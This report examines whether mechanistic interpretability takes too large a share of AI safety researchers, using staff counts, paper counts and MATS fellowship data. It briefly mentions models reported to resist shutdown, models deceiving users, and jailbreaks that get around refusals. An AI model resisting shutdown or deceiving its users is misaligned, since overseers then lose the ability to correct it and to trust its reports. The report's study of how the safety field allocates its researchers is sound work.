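# Does mechanistic interpretability draw too much of the AI safety talent pool?

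## What is the complaint about interpretability and talent?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its answers, through analysis of the calculations inside it. It is also a popular way into AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Some safety researchers think it has become too popular. They argue that newcomers choose it because it is easy to start, easy for others to judge and pleasant to think about, which leaves too few people working on harder, less attractive problems. Defenders reply that a few hundred people is not many for such a large question. They add that the recruits tend to suit the work unusually well, and that some of them would otherwise do no safety research.

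Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, belongs to both camps. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, recorded in July 2025 for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said he expected the field to be oversubscribed relative to other safety work. He also said that AI safety has far too few people overall, and that he wants more in every area, including his own.

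### What the field does

A neural network turns an input into an output through simple arithmetic, using a very long list of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the outputs are good. Because nobody chooses them by hand, engineers can look at every parameter and still not know what any of them means. The same is true of activations, the intermediate results the network computes. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, defines interpretability's task as reverse engineering what networks have learned "into human-understandable algorithms and concepts".

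For example, when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, answers Austin. It might have memorised that answer, or it might first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. The output would be the same either way. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers looked for features, which are patterns of activation that correspond to a recognisable concept. They found features for Dallas being in Texas, followed by separate ones for Austin being the capital of Texas. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, the answer changed to Sacramento. If the model had only memorised a pairing of Dallas with Austin, swapping the state should not have changed the answer in this way.

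This work is slow. In March 2025, Anthropic reported that the method captured only a fraction of the model's total computation, even on short prompts, and that a person needed a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words. The company wrote that it would have to improve both the method and the way researchers make sense of the results, perhaps with help from AI, to handle much longer texts.

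Plenty of research explains models without going to these lengths. For example, researchers can fit a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to tell apart activations from prompts they have labelled harmful or harmless. A working probe shows that the network contains information about harmfulness, but not how the network arrived at that information or what happens to it next. Nanda pointed out to 80,000 Hours that probes are much older than mechanistic interpretability. His own team sometimes does not examine a model's internals at all. When another group reported that models were resisting shutdown, one of Nanda's colleagues read the models' written reasoning and guessed that they had confused two instructions, and the resistance disappeared after he or she reworded the prompts.

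Interpretability, in the broad sense, is any research that explains a model's behaviour, usually from its internals. Mechanistic interpretability is the part of it that reverse-engineers the computations inside a trained network. The Dallas experiment is both. A probe for harmful prompts is interpretability, but people disagree about whether it is also mechanistic. Nanda's one-line definition of mechanistic interpretability, using the internals of a model to understand it, would include the probe. The distinction matters when counting researchers, because many headcounts use the broad category, while the people complaining usually mean the narrow one.

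### What it competes with

The other kinds of safety work that want recruits fall roughly into five groups.

- **Evaluations** are tests of what a model can do or tends to do: whether it could help someone build a weapon, say, or whether it deceives its users when deception pays.
- **Oversight and control** covers ways to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot easily check, and ways to limit the damage if a system turns out to be working against its operators.
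- **Robustness** research tries to make models hold up under deliberate attack, for example against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.
- **Theory** asks more basic questions, such as when a person could be justified in trusting an AI system in the first place.
- **Governance** deals with the laws, standards and institutions around AI, and includes technical work that regulators need.

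Nanda told Wiblin that control had fewer teaching materials and easy ways in than his own field. He said the same of model organisms, models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the misbehaviour. He also worried that few people seemed excited about oversight and robustness, the areas that aim most directly at making an AI system safe in the first place.

The research areas overlap. The Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit in Berkeley, looks for a mathematically grounded way to explain mechanistically how networks behave, so its work is both theory and interpretability. It was one of the groups fellows could choose in MATS's *Summer 2026* programme. MATS is a large research fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, and its list of projects gives a fair idea of how much the work differs between areas. One control project required solid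 Python skills. For a theory project, the mentor's rule of thumb was that a candidate's fit is roughly philosophical skill multiplied by mathematical skill.

### How a newcomer gets in, and who decides

Most people start on their own and don't need to be admitted anywhere at that stage. Nanda advises beginners in mechanistic interpretability to skip the twenty background papers and start with tiny two-week projects that they can feel free to abandon. They can do this at home with a model that anyone can download and little computing power. They choose their own topics, though the available tutorials and guides influence the choice.

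People often take a course next, and its organisers decide whom to admit and what to teach. Some courses survey all of AI safety, while others, such as ARENA, teach the engineering and include tutorials on interpretability. Courses also serve as a rough entry standard for later programmes. MATS told applicants for its winter 2023-24 cohort that the ideal candidate would know about as much as a graduate of a well-known introductory alignment course and would also have done technical research at postgraduate level.

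The next step is a mentored fellowship, which is competitive. MATS has supported more than 500 researchers since late 2021, according to *Applying to MATS*. For summer 2026, it planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors, with 10 to 12 weeks of full-time research and a possible extension of 6 to 12 months.

The programme's executive first chose the mentors, according to the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* by Rocket Drew, Ryan Kidd and Laura Vaughan. It considered how much each research agenda might reduce catastrophic risk, what trusted experts thought of it, and what the mentor would otherwise do with the time. The mentors then chose the fellows, whose work therefore depended on both choices. Money was short that winter, so the executive also decided how many fellows each mentor could have. The programme accepted 15% of its 429 applicants, and acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33% across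 mentors.

An applicant's own preferences therefore matter less here than when someone chooses a research area privately. If the executive picks many interpretability mentors, the cohort will contain many interpretability fellows, even if the applicants might have accepted other areas. The executive knew this and listed the risk of accidentally steering the whole field among its considerations. Funders also had some influence, since the number of places depended on donations, which depended partly on how much donors liked the mentors.

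The process has since become more centralised, so central staff now largely determine which applicants mentors see, though mentors still rank them. According to a MATS (2026) analysis of fellow selection, about 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort. A language model screened the applications, scoring them against set criteria, and about 600 people reached the individual research groups, which MATS calls streams. Each stream reviewed and ranked its own applicants, and about 120 received offers. Nanda ran a separate process in parallel.

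The same analysis complicates the idea of a single talent pool. Interpretability streams gave heavy weight to mathematics and research skills, while oversight and control streams gave more weight to software engineering and soft skills. Some applicants would do well at either, but an excellent candidate for one may not be excellent for the other.

After the fellowship, other people again make the decision. Some fellows stay for the extension. In winter 2023-24, 42 fellows asked the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, to pay for it, and 30 got the money. Others apply to hiring managers for jobs, to universities and supervisors for doctorates, or to grantmakers for money to do independent research. *Applying to MATS* reports that about 80% of alumni now work in AI safety or security. The fellowship therefore looks like an important step into the field, though the figure doesn't show how many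 alumni stayed in the research area where they trained.

### How the argument has run

- **2023:** Stephen Casper and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie publish separate critiques of interpretability research.
- **May 2024:** MATS reviews its winter cohort in the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, and *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with people in the field.
- **October 2024:** *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* appears on the forum LessWrong.
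- **July 2025:** Wiblin interviews Nanda.
- **December 2025:** Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announces its turn to pragmatic interpretability, meaning interpretability judged by measurable progress on safety-relevant tasks.
- **June 2026:** Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett publish *PSA* (2026), on how few people work directly on aligning superintelligent AI.

### Four claims in one

"Interpretability takes too much of the talent" sounds like one claim. It is at least four, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

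**Interpretability's share of the people is large.** This claim can be checked by counting, but any percentage depends on who is included in the total. Nguyen and Barnett included only people working directly on making superintelligent AI follow human values or instructions. Their list of alignment researchers came to one non-profit, one group announced the day before, parts of Google DeepMind and some scattered individuals. A reply to *PSA* put the number doing direct alignment work at probably a few hundred, partly because it included mechanistic interpretability.

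**People choose the field for reasons other than its value.** Nanda calls it a "nerd snipe", slang for a puzzle that a certain kind of person finds too absorbing to leave alone. *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* makes a harsher charge, that many training programmes prepare people for well-paid, prestigious jobs and treat this as a stand-in for reducing AI risk. If these claims are true, they would explain how the field could keep growing after it had enough people, but they wouldn't show that it has too many, because people can do very useful work for frivolous reasons.

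**One more researcher adds less in interpretability than elsewhere.** This claim is about marginal value, or what the next person adds, which can differ greatly from the average value of the people already there. Interpretability could have produced the best results in all of AI safety and still be the wrong place for the next recruit, if the best projects already have someone on them. Conversely, a field with a disappointing record may have just found a method that needs many people. The complaint depends mostly on this claim, because a large share of the talent pool isn't a problem in itself.

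**Other safety work loses people as a result.** This depends on what the recruits would have done instead. When a physics graduate joins an interpretability team, control research loses her only if she would otherwise have gone into control rather than, say, taken a job at an ordinary software company. Nanda thinks that people in AI safety exaggerate how easily researchers can move between subfields, and says he would be much less effective in another one, partly because he depends on quick feedback from his experiments. Yet he told Wiblin that someone with no strong preference should go somewhere more neglected.

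That advice makes sense only if a person can accept some of these claims and doubt others. The next researcher might add more in control or oversight than in interpretability, even if most interpretability recruits would never have gone into those fields. In that case, the complaint is only useful as advice for people who are still choosing a field. But if most of the recruits would have gone into control or oversight, every popular interpretability course draws researchers away from that work.

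## How many people work on interpretability?

Probably a few hundred people do interpretability research as part of AI safety. That would make it one of the largest areas in the field, with roughly a fifth of the technical researchers. Nobody keeps a register, so every figure comes from staff pages, paper counts or guesswork. Nanda, speaking to Wiblin in July 2025, guessed that mechanistic interpretability had grown to "a couple of hundred people". He is well placed to know, but judging whether interpretability takes too large a share also requires a count of everyone else in AI safety.

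### Counting staff

In September 2025, Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* listed about 70 organisations that do technical AI safety research and estimated the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) at each, where one FTE is one person's full-time work. McAleese looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and published research, then made what McAleese called "an intuitive guess". The guesses came to 604 FTEs at active organisations. A separate list of non-technical organisations, which work on things like policy and advocacy, came to about 500.

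Each technical organisation in the list has one category. The post doesn't give staff totals by category, but the rows for the active organisations add up as follows.

| Category | FTEs | Share of 604 |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical safety research | 190 | 31% |
| Interpretability | 122 | 20% |
| Evaluations | 100 | 17% |
| Safety of large language models | 82 | 14% |
| Safety of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | 29 | 5% |
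| AI security | 21 | 3% |
| AI control | 11 | 2% |
| Everything else | 49 | 8% |

Ten organisations make up the interpretability row. Anthropic has 40 FTEs, the start-up Goodfire 29, the research lab Transluce 15, David Bau's university group 12 and Timaeus 8. Max Tegmark's group and Tilde have 5 each, Guide Labs has 4, and Simplex and Decode Research have 2 each.

McAleese lists miscellaneous research, language model safety and interpretability as the three largest categories by both organisations and FTEs. By the table's FTE figures, evaluations should be third, ahead of language model safety, but interpretability is in the top three either way. Since the miscellaneous category mostly contains groups that do several things, interpretability is the largest category focused on a single subject.

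The post also gives two different totals. Its text gives 629 FTEs, including 25 at three organisations that have closed, and the table's rows add up to 629, but the total printed under the table is 645. The 645 is probably left over from an earlier version, which listed the organisation Apart Research twice until a commenter noticed. Dividing by 645 instead of 629 would lower interpretability's share by only about one percentage point.

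Giving each organisation a single label affects the count much more. All 40 of Anthropic's safety researchers count as interpretability researchers, although the company also has people who test models for deception or shape a model's character. Without Anthropic, the interpretability row falls to 82 FTEs, or about 14% of the total.

The interpretability count also leaves out some researchers. Google DeepMind's 30 FTEs, including Nanda's team, are in the miscellaneous row. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual catalogue of the field, lists interpretability as one of seven safety groups at the company. OpenAI, whose 15 FTEs are listed under language model safety, also has an interpretability group.

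Two extreme cases bound the two errors. The share would be 14% if nobody at these three companies worked on interpretability, and 28% if all 85 of their safety researchers did. Neither case is plausible, so the true share is somewhere in between, and 20% may be closer to it than one would expect from such a crude method.

Interpretability makes up about 11% of the whole field if the 500 people in non-technical work are included. That is the better figure for a newcomer who could go into either research or policy. For someone who only wants to do technical research, 20% is more relevant.

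### What the commenters disputed

Several readers thought McAleese's numbers were too low. One put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40 people, and another was surprised by how small the figures for Google DeepMind and Anthropic were. McAleese replied that the estimates covered teams working full-time on safety or interpretability, and conceded that the estimates could miss many employees who work on safety some of the time.

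Another commenter noticed that McAleese's figures for past years were higher than those in a similar count from 2022. Perhaps each new count includes people who had worked on safety for years but had not been listed before. If so, the commenter suggested, the 2025 total might also be 50 to 100% too low. McAleese gave two other reasons for the increase: the new list included more organisations, and the new model was based on a different assumption about how organisations grow.

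If the commenter is right that the real total is about 1,200, interpretability's share depends on how many of the people McAleese missed work on it. The share would be 10% if none of them do, and would stay at 20% if interpretability is as common among them as among the people McAleese counted.

The growth rate is less certain. McAleese fitted a curve to the data and got growth of 21% a year in technical FTEs. But the model uses each organisation's 2025 staff figure for every year since its founding, so it assigns Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it started. McAleese's estimate for the whole field in 2015 was about 50 people, but a commenter who was around then remembered at most 30, and McAleese agreed that the estimate was too high. Overestimating the early years makes growth look slower, so the real rate was probably above 21%.

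Interpretability was very popular among people starting new technical safety organisations in 2024. Organisations that started that year account for 83 FTEs in the table, and 57 of those, more than two thirds, are at interpretability organisations. Goodfire and Transluce together have 44. The founding dates don't show hiring at older organisations, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which has 50 FTEs in evaluations.

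### Counting papers

Papers are easier to count than people. For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) searched company websites and a preprint server for safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They put each of the 80 papers they found into the category that fitted best. Mechanistic interpretability had 19 papers (24%), second only to research on improving human feedback, which had 31. There was one paper on model organisms and none on control.

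This count covers only the narrower field, so a share of 24% looks high next to McAleese's 20% for interpretability in general. But Delaney and colleagues point out that interpretability results are fairly unproblematic to release, while a company may withhold some robustness research so that attackers can't learn how its defences work. Two equally large teams could therefore publish very different numbers of papers.

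The collection also has gaps. Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind wrote in a comment on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a forum post about the study, that it missed about half of his company's mechanistic interpretability output. This is a reason to raise the 24% only if the data for the other categories were more complete, and Conmy didn't check those.

The companies also produce only a small part of the research. Delaney and colleagues found two company papers on unlearning, which is research on making models forget dangerous knowledge. Another commenter on *IAPS* wouldn't have been surprised to find more than 90 papers on unlearning from outside the companies.

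*How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) is a much larger count. It covers the three main machine learning conferences from 2019 to 2026, except for one that had not yet taken place. Based on titles and abstracts, a language model classed 2,328 of the 55,794 accepted papers as AI safety papers and sorted those by subject. Interpretability came first with 657, or 28%. Methods of training models to behave well had 457, adversarial robustness had 298, and control had nine. Adversarial robustness had been the largest subject until interpretability overtook it in 2023.

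These paper counts are a poor measure of the share of people working in each area. McAleese's table has about 11 interpretability researchers for every control researcher, but the conferences have 73 interpretability papers for every control paper. Differences in how much each researcher produces are very unlikely to explain that gap. The conference count also leaves out blog posts, reports and preprints, which make up a lot of safety work.

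A count that includes blog posts gives a more believable ratio. Arb Research's *Shallow review* lists 22 pieces of work on control from the year to November 2025 and about 200 on interpretability, which it calls white-box safety. That is roughly nine on interpretability for each one on control, close to the ratio of staff. Interpretability makes up about 26% of all the work listed under the review's research agendas. Even this count probably favours interpretability a little, because the review, as Arb Research admits, mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", the sort one can already write a paper about.

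### Academics who don't call it safety

McAleese's interpretability row contains only two university groups, Bau's and Tegmark's, with 17 FTEs between them. Far more academics than that study the internals of neural networks, but the list covers only safety organisations, and most of these academics don't work at one.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* compares papers' affiliations and acknowledgements with a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. Of the 954 conference papers on safety from 2026 whose text could be retrieved, only 150 had a listed group as their main backer or among their funders. The check is thought to miss about 10% of affiliations, but even allowing for that, more than four in five papers came from outside the organised safety field. These figures cover all safety subjects, of which interpretability is the largest. In a 2024 comment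 on *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, McAleese wrote that safety work in academia had probably grown faster than the new organisations, so the true number of people could be much higher.

Workshops show some of this academic population. The first academic workshop on mechanistic interpretability was held at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Vienna in July 2024. ICML (2024) lists 93 accepted papers. The organisers wrote that industry and academia had relatively separate threads of work, each with its own notation and terminology. In their announcement, *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* (2024), they called the workshop a lagging indicator of the subject's growing legitimacy as an academic field.

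Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, their proposal for a third workshop, that the second drew more than 600 people at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. That is about five times McAleese's figure for all of interpretability, but attendance is not a count of researchers. Anyone with a pass for the conference's workshops could attend the 2024 workshop, and a popular subject attracts people who are merely curious.

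The number of workshop papers can't be added to the number of conference papers either. In its call for papers, the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2026) welcomed papers already accepted by the main conference, so the same paper can appear in both counts.

Researchers who study language have their own workshop. BlackboxNLP (2025), the eighth in a series on analysing language models, received 99 submissions and accepted 28 full papers and 26 extended abstracts. Its topics included how to steer a model's output, how models memorise text and how to tell whether an explanation is faithful to the model. Many of these topics would also fit a mechanistic interpretability workshop, but researchers can work on any of them without being worried about catastrophic risk.

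Interpretability may suit academia. Delaney and colleagues note that researchers can improve interpretability techniques without the largest models, which universities often can't access, and that the results make good papers, which academics need for their careers.

Whether these people belong in the count depends on what it is for. A linguist who would have studied language models anyway has not been drawn away from other AI safety work. But she may solve a problem that a safety researcher was planning to work on, so an estimate of how neglected interpretability is should include her. The field could therefore be more crowded than McAleese's table suggests, while taking a smaller share of AI safety researchers than the paper counts suggest.

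Part-time work causes a similar problem. A doctoral student who writes one interpretability paper between two on other topics counts as much as a full-time researcher in a tally of papers' authors, but is only a fraction of an FTE. McAleese's method will usually miss the student altogether.

### Where interpretability ends

The numbers also differ because people define interpretability differently. "People mean many different things by 'interpretability'", Anthropic tells applicants in a job advertisement for its own team, which wants to discover how a network's parameters map to meaningful algorithms. That is much narrower than Nanda's definition, which includes even a simple probe.

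McAleese counts Transluce's 15 FTEs as interpretability, but Arb Research puts its main agenda, building AI tools that explain other AI systems, under a heading about getting AI to solve the problem. Both count the Alignment Research Center's search for mechanistic explanations of networks as theory. In the conference data, some research on explaining models isn't counted as safety research, because the classifier had a separate class for truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI.

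In its review, Arb Research estimates that reverse engineering has 100 to 200 full-time-equivalent staff, sparse coding (the family of methods that split a model's activations into separate concepts) has 50 to 100, and pragmatic interpretability has 30 to 60. For comparison, it estimates 5 to 50 for control.

These ranges are wide because the reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, used only public information and let the same person appear under several agendas. The 14 interpretability agendas add up to about 380 to 930 FTEs, but that isn't a headcount, since it may include some researchers three or four times. Reverse engineering and sparse coding, the two agendas closest to the narrow meaning of mechanistic interpretability, add up to 150 to 300 FTEs before removing the overlap, which is consistent with Nanda's estimate of a couple of hundred.

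The same review estimates that more than 500 FTEs work, "in some sense", on iterative alignment, the everyday process of adjusting a model until its outputs are better. Most of them are on the AI companies' post-training teams, which turn a raw model into a usable product. McAleese's figures for the companies are far too small to include many of these people. Adding 500 of them to McAleese's total would lower interpretability's share from 20% to about 11%.

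Whether to add these 500 people to the count depends mostly on whether today's training methods will carry over to much more powerful systems. People who think they will can count all 500 as working on alignment. Those who expect the methods to fail when it matters most will see the work as product improvement, and will find that interpretability takes up a lot of what is left. Many critics of interpretability probably hold something like this second view, so interpretability looks larger to them than it does to a typical engineer at an AI company.

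### Next to the rest of AI

By any count, far fewer people work on interpretability than on building AI. CSET (2026), a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that about 519,000 people in the United States worked on AI development in March 2026, or more than 4,000 for every interpretability researcher in McAleese's table. The estimate includes people who design, train, fine-tune, scale and deploy AI systems, but not those who only use AI tools in other jobs.

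The comparison isn't quite fair, because most of those developers don't work on the most advanced models. But even if only one in a hundred did, there would still be more than 40 of them for each interpretability researcher, and that counts only American developers but interpretability researchers worldwide.

The gap may also be widening. A commenter on McAleese's post estimated that research to improve AI capabilities was growing by 30 to 40% a year, while McAleese calculated 21% for technical safety. A field growing at 21% takes more than three and a half years to double, compared with a little over two years at 35%, the midpoint of the commenter's range. The 21% figure is probably too low, so the real difference may be smaller.

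A commenter also compared technical AI safety with big scientific projects. According to rough figures the commenter got from ChatGPT, the Human Genome Project had about 3,000 researchers, and about as many work on site at the particle physics laboratory CERN. The entire technical safety field in McAleese's count would be only about a fifth of that size.

Interpretability can be a large part of AI safety and still be very small in the world, and the two facts matter for different decisions. If 40 of the 122 interpretability researchers in McAleese's table moved to control, the number of people working on control would rise from 11 to 51, which would transform that field. The number of safety researchers for each person building AI would stay the same.

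## What share of newcomers are trained in interpretability?

In early 2026, about a quarter of MATS worked on interpretability. Two years earlier, the share was between 37% and 52%, depending on what one counts. MATS had 120 fellows in summer 2026, equal to about a fifth of the 604 technical staff McAleese counted in the whole field. A programme that large can shift the mix of subjects in AI safety within a few years, while staff counts mostly reflect earlier choices.

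### MATS, cohort by cohort

MATS has described its cohorts in several ways, so the figures below don't all measure the same thing. Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, gave the most recent figure in a January 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, titled *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*.

| Cohort | Share | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | about 20% | Final projects that involved mechanistic interpretability |
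| Winter 2023-24 | 52% | Final presentations that featured interpretability |
| Winter 2023-24 | 44% | Fellows' research on interpretability, by Kidd's count |
| Winter 2023-24 | 37% | Final presentations that featured mechanistic interpretability |
| Summer 2024 | 35% | Fellows' research on interpretability, as planned beforehand |
| Winter 2024-25 | 23% | Fellows whose mentor was in the interpretability track |
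| January 2026 | about 26% | Interpretability's part of the programme, in fellows or possibly mentors |

The three figures for winter 2023-24 describe the same 63 fellows. The highest, 52%, includes every presentation at the closing symposium that featured interpretability of any kind. Counting only mechanistic interpretability lowers the share to 37%. Kidd's 44% lies in between, probably because Kidd put each project under one main subject, while a talk that featured interpretability could also be about another subject, such as evaluations.

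Mechanistic interpretability made up 37% of the talks, and interpretability as a whole made up 52%. If every fellow gave one talk, the difference is about ten people, and either side of the debate could accurately cite the share of the cohort that suits its case. The 37% figure is fairer for judging the complaint, but the later figures cover only the broad category.

In summer 2023, only about a fifth of final MATS projects involved mechanistic interpretability, while a third involved evaluations or demonstrations of what models can do. There is no summer figure for interpretability as a whole, so we compare that fifth with the 37% for mechanistic interpretability the following winter. The share nearly doubled in about half a year. Small cohorts can swing like this when mentors come and go, and MATS went from 15 mentors that summer to 23 in the winter, 16 of them new.

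The fall after early 2024 was larger. MATS had decided to reduce interpretability's share. For summer 2024, Kidd planned on 35% for interpretability, with oversight and control rising from 17% to 27%. In winter 2024-25, MATS placed 18 of its 77 fellows, or 23%, with mentors in the interpretability track. Oversight and control, with 24 fellows, had become the largest track.

Some of this fall could come from the change in method. The 44% is a share of research projects, while the 23% is the share of fellows whose mentors were in the interpretability track, and a fellow with an oversight mentor can still do an interpretability project. But the change in method is unlikely to explain the whole fall. Mechanistic interpretability alone accounted for 37% in winter 2023-24, well above the 23% for all interpretability a year later. For the later figure to reach 37%, about ten of the other 59 fellows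 would have to have been doing mechanistic interpretability under mentors MATS had put in other tracks.

The apparent rise from 23% to 26% by January 2026 means little. In a cohort of 77, three percentage points is about two people, and Kidd, speaking from memory or a chart, gave the shares as "something like" 27% for evaluations, 26% for interpretability and 18% for oversight and control. The interviewer had asked about mentors, but it is unclear whether Kidd's shares are of mentors or fellows. The series also has no figure for summer 2025, so we can't tell whether the share rose or fell in between. The series does show a peak in early 2024 and then a fall to about a quarter.

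A smaller share doesn't necessarily mean fewer people. Kidd's 44% of 63 fellows is about 28 people, and a quarter of the 120 fellows in summer 2026 would be 30. The number of interpretability fellows dipped to 18 in winter 2024-25 and has probably recovered since, because MATS has grown. In autumn 2026, MATS began running three cohorts a year, so it could soon train more people in interpretability each year than it did at the peak. The share is useful for judging the balance between subjects, but the number of people matters more for whether interpretability has enough researchers.

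A quarter is still slightly more than interpretability's share of the field's staff, which was about 20% of technical researchers in McAleese's count. The MATS figure includes governance fellows, and leaving them out would raise it from 26% to about 28%. The two figures seem to cover similar work, since every interpretability mentor Kidd named in the interview, apart from Nanda, came from an organisation that McAleese also listed under interpretability, such as Goodfire or Timaeus. So if all fellows stayed in their subject, MATS would now be slightly raising interpretability's share of the field, and in early 2024 it would have been raising it much faster.

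### The new tracks

For summer 2026, MATS replaced the tracks on which most of these figures are based. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that the new tracks are based on the type of work and the type of person who does it, rather than on ideas about how research might reduce risk. Interpretability is now part of a large "empirical" track, together with control, oversight, evaluations and robustness. MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* still lists it there for winter 2027.

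The new empirical track is too broad to continue the series because it groups interpretability with evaluations and control. According to MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 107 of the 126 offers for summer 2026 went to people who had selected this track. Applicants could select several tracks, so some of the 107 may have ended up in a different one.

MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* partly addresses this problem, because it groups by subject the 34 streams that recruited through the empirical track. Eight of them did interpretability. Between them, those eight ranked 41 applicants, or 22% of the 189 whom any MATS stream ranked.

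This is a share of ranked applicants, so the share of fellows may differ. A third of the ranked applicants went onto a waiting list instead of getting an offer, and some of the 41 may have joined a stream in another subject that had also ranked them. One group, Team Shard, counts as both interpretability and control. But the 41 don't include Nanda's picks, or people ranked by any interpretability stream that recruited only through the theory track. Nanda usually takes about eight fellows, and adding eight brings the share back to about a quarter.

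Later cohorts will be even harder to compare. In autumn 2026 MATS added a biosecurity track and another for people who want to found organisations or build the field. Growth in these tracks would lower interpretability's share of all fellows even if no technical researcher changed subject.

### How many people want to do it

MATS could have trained more people in interpretability than it did. In 2024, Kidd looked at the research interests of 1,331 applicants and 54 potential mentors for the next two cohorts. Interpretability was the most popular subject among both applicants and mentors.

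Of the 87 prospective mentors who applied to MATS for winter 2024-25, 24 worked on interpretability, more than on any other subject. MATS accepted seven of them (29%), compared with 11 of 18 (61%) in oversight and control. If it had accepted the same proportion of applicants in every subject, interpretability would have had about 28% of the mentors instead of 18%.

By summer 2026, interpretability may no longer have been the favourite among applicants. A total of 804 people reached the stage at which they could apply to individual streams. (The figure of about 600 in MATS's overview covers only those who got there on their score for empirical work.) The applications to the empirical streams look like this:

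| Subject | Streams | Applied to at least one | Ranked by at least one | Chance of being ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 604 | 41 | 6.8% |
| Capability evaluations | 11 | 699 | 60 | 8.6% |
| Control and oversight | 13 | 627 | 59 | 9.4% |

Interpretability had the fewest applicants, but it also had the fewest streams, and an applicant is more likely to find an appealing stream among 13 in control than among eight in interpretability. The table also leaves out Nanda's stream, probably the best-known in the subject. Interpretability streams ranked the smallest proportion of their applicants, so they still had plenty of people who wanted to join.

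Most of the interpretability applicants were also open to other work. Of the 804 people at this stage, 604 applied to interpretability and 699 to evaluations, so at least 499 must have applied to both. That is more than four fifths of the interpretability applicants. MATS lets people apply to as many streams as they like, so a second application takes little effort and may only be a fallback.

The applicant pool has also grown, from 1,184 completed applications for summer 2024 to 2,210 for summer 2026, according to MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* The number of applicants who prefer interpretability could easily be larger than in 2024, even if their share is smaller.

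### Neel Nanda's stream

The mentor list is the easiest part of a cohort to see from outside, but it is a poor guide to what the fellows work on. When MATS published its mentors for summer 2024, a commenter counted 11 of 39 in mechanistic interpretability (28%), compared with roughly 8 of 23 the winter before (35%). Kidd's shares of fellows' research were higher, at 35% and 44% respectively. Part of the gap exists because the commenter counted only mechanistic interpretability. Some mentors also take far more fellows than others, as Nanda, who had ten that winter, pointed out.

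Those ten fellows were 16% of the cohort. If all of them worked on interpretability, removing this mentor and their fellows would have lowered interpretability's share from 44% to about a third. Interpretability mentors also had more fellows than other mentors in winter 2024-25, though the gap was smaller, with averages of 2.6 and 1.9. Interpretability therefore accounted for 23% of fellows but 18% of mentors.

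Nanda also trains many people who never become his fellows. He runs his own admissions. He asks applicants to spend about 12 hours, and no more than 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice and send him a write-up. For the cohort that started in January 2026, he planned to invite about 32 of them to a paid five-week online phase. Participants prepare part-time for the first three weeks, then work full-time in pairs on a research project for the last two. He then chooses about eight people, mostly based on these projects, for 12 weeks of in-person research.

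*Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025), the announcement for the next round, again gives about 32 places in the online phase, which ran in February and March 2026. That number has barely changed since winter 2023-24, when 30 people started and ten continued. Another 14 took part that winter as auditors, knowing that they couldn't continue.

About 24 people in each round therefore get some training in interpretability but no place with Nanda. In the summer 2025 round, five of them found other mentors in MATS, and Arthur Conmy, who leads a stream on testing interpretability techniques, also interviews people Nanda couldn't take. In summer 2026, 23 of Nanda's trainees were also in MATS's ordinary admissions process. According to MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, 13 of them (57%) were ranked by at least one stream, compared with 19% of all empirical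 applicants who applied to streams. Nanda himself may have ranked some of those 13, so the figures don't show how much other mentors valued the training.

The cohort figures leave out the 24 people who left after Nanda's online phase, and counting them could substantially raise interpretability's share of newcomers. If 30 of the 120 fellows in summer 2026 worked on interpretability, adding these 24 would raise its share of everyone trained from 25% to about 38%. That is an upper limit, because some of the 24 became fellows elsewhere in MATS, and five weeks online, partly part-time, is much less training than a full fellowship.

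The stream's training has also changed. In 2025 Nanda told applicants he had become fairly pessimistic about completely reverse-engineering models and was more interested in studying their high-level properties and using interpretability in practice. For summer 2026, MATS told applicants that his fellows, like his own team, needn't always look inside the model. Nanda had worked with about 60 fellows by then, so a change in his interests affects much of the programme's interpretability training. The share of newcomers who learn to reverse-engineer networks has therefore probably fallen further since 2024 than the share in interpretability as a whole.

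### Is MATS typical?

The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) is a part-time, remote programme in which newcomers work with a mentor for three months. It offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026, and 18 of them were in mechanistic interpretability. That is at most 14%, about half of MATS's share.

Much of the difference comes from what the two programmes cover. SPAR had about 45 projects on policy and governance and 11 on biosecurity. Its other technical categories were alignment, evaluations and control (about 58 projects) and security (about 21). Mechanistic interpretability makes up about 19% of the technical entries, though some projects appear in more than one category. SPAR also uses the narrow label, so an alignment project that relies on a probe might not be counted as interpretability. Technical newcomers at SPAR are probably somewhat less likely to work on interpretability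 than those at MATS, but we can't tell by how much from these numbers.

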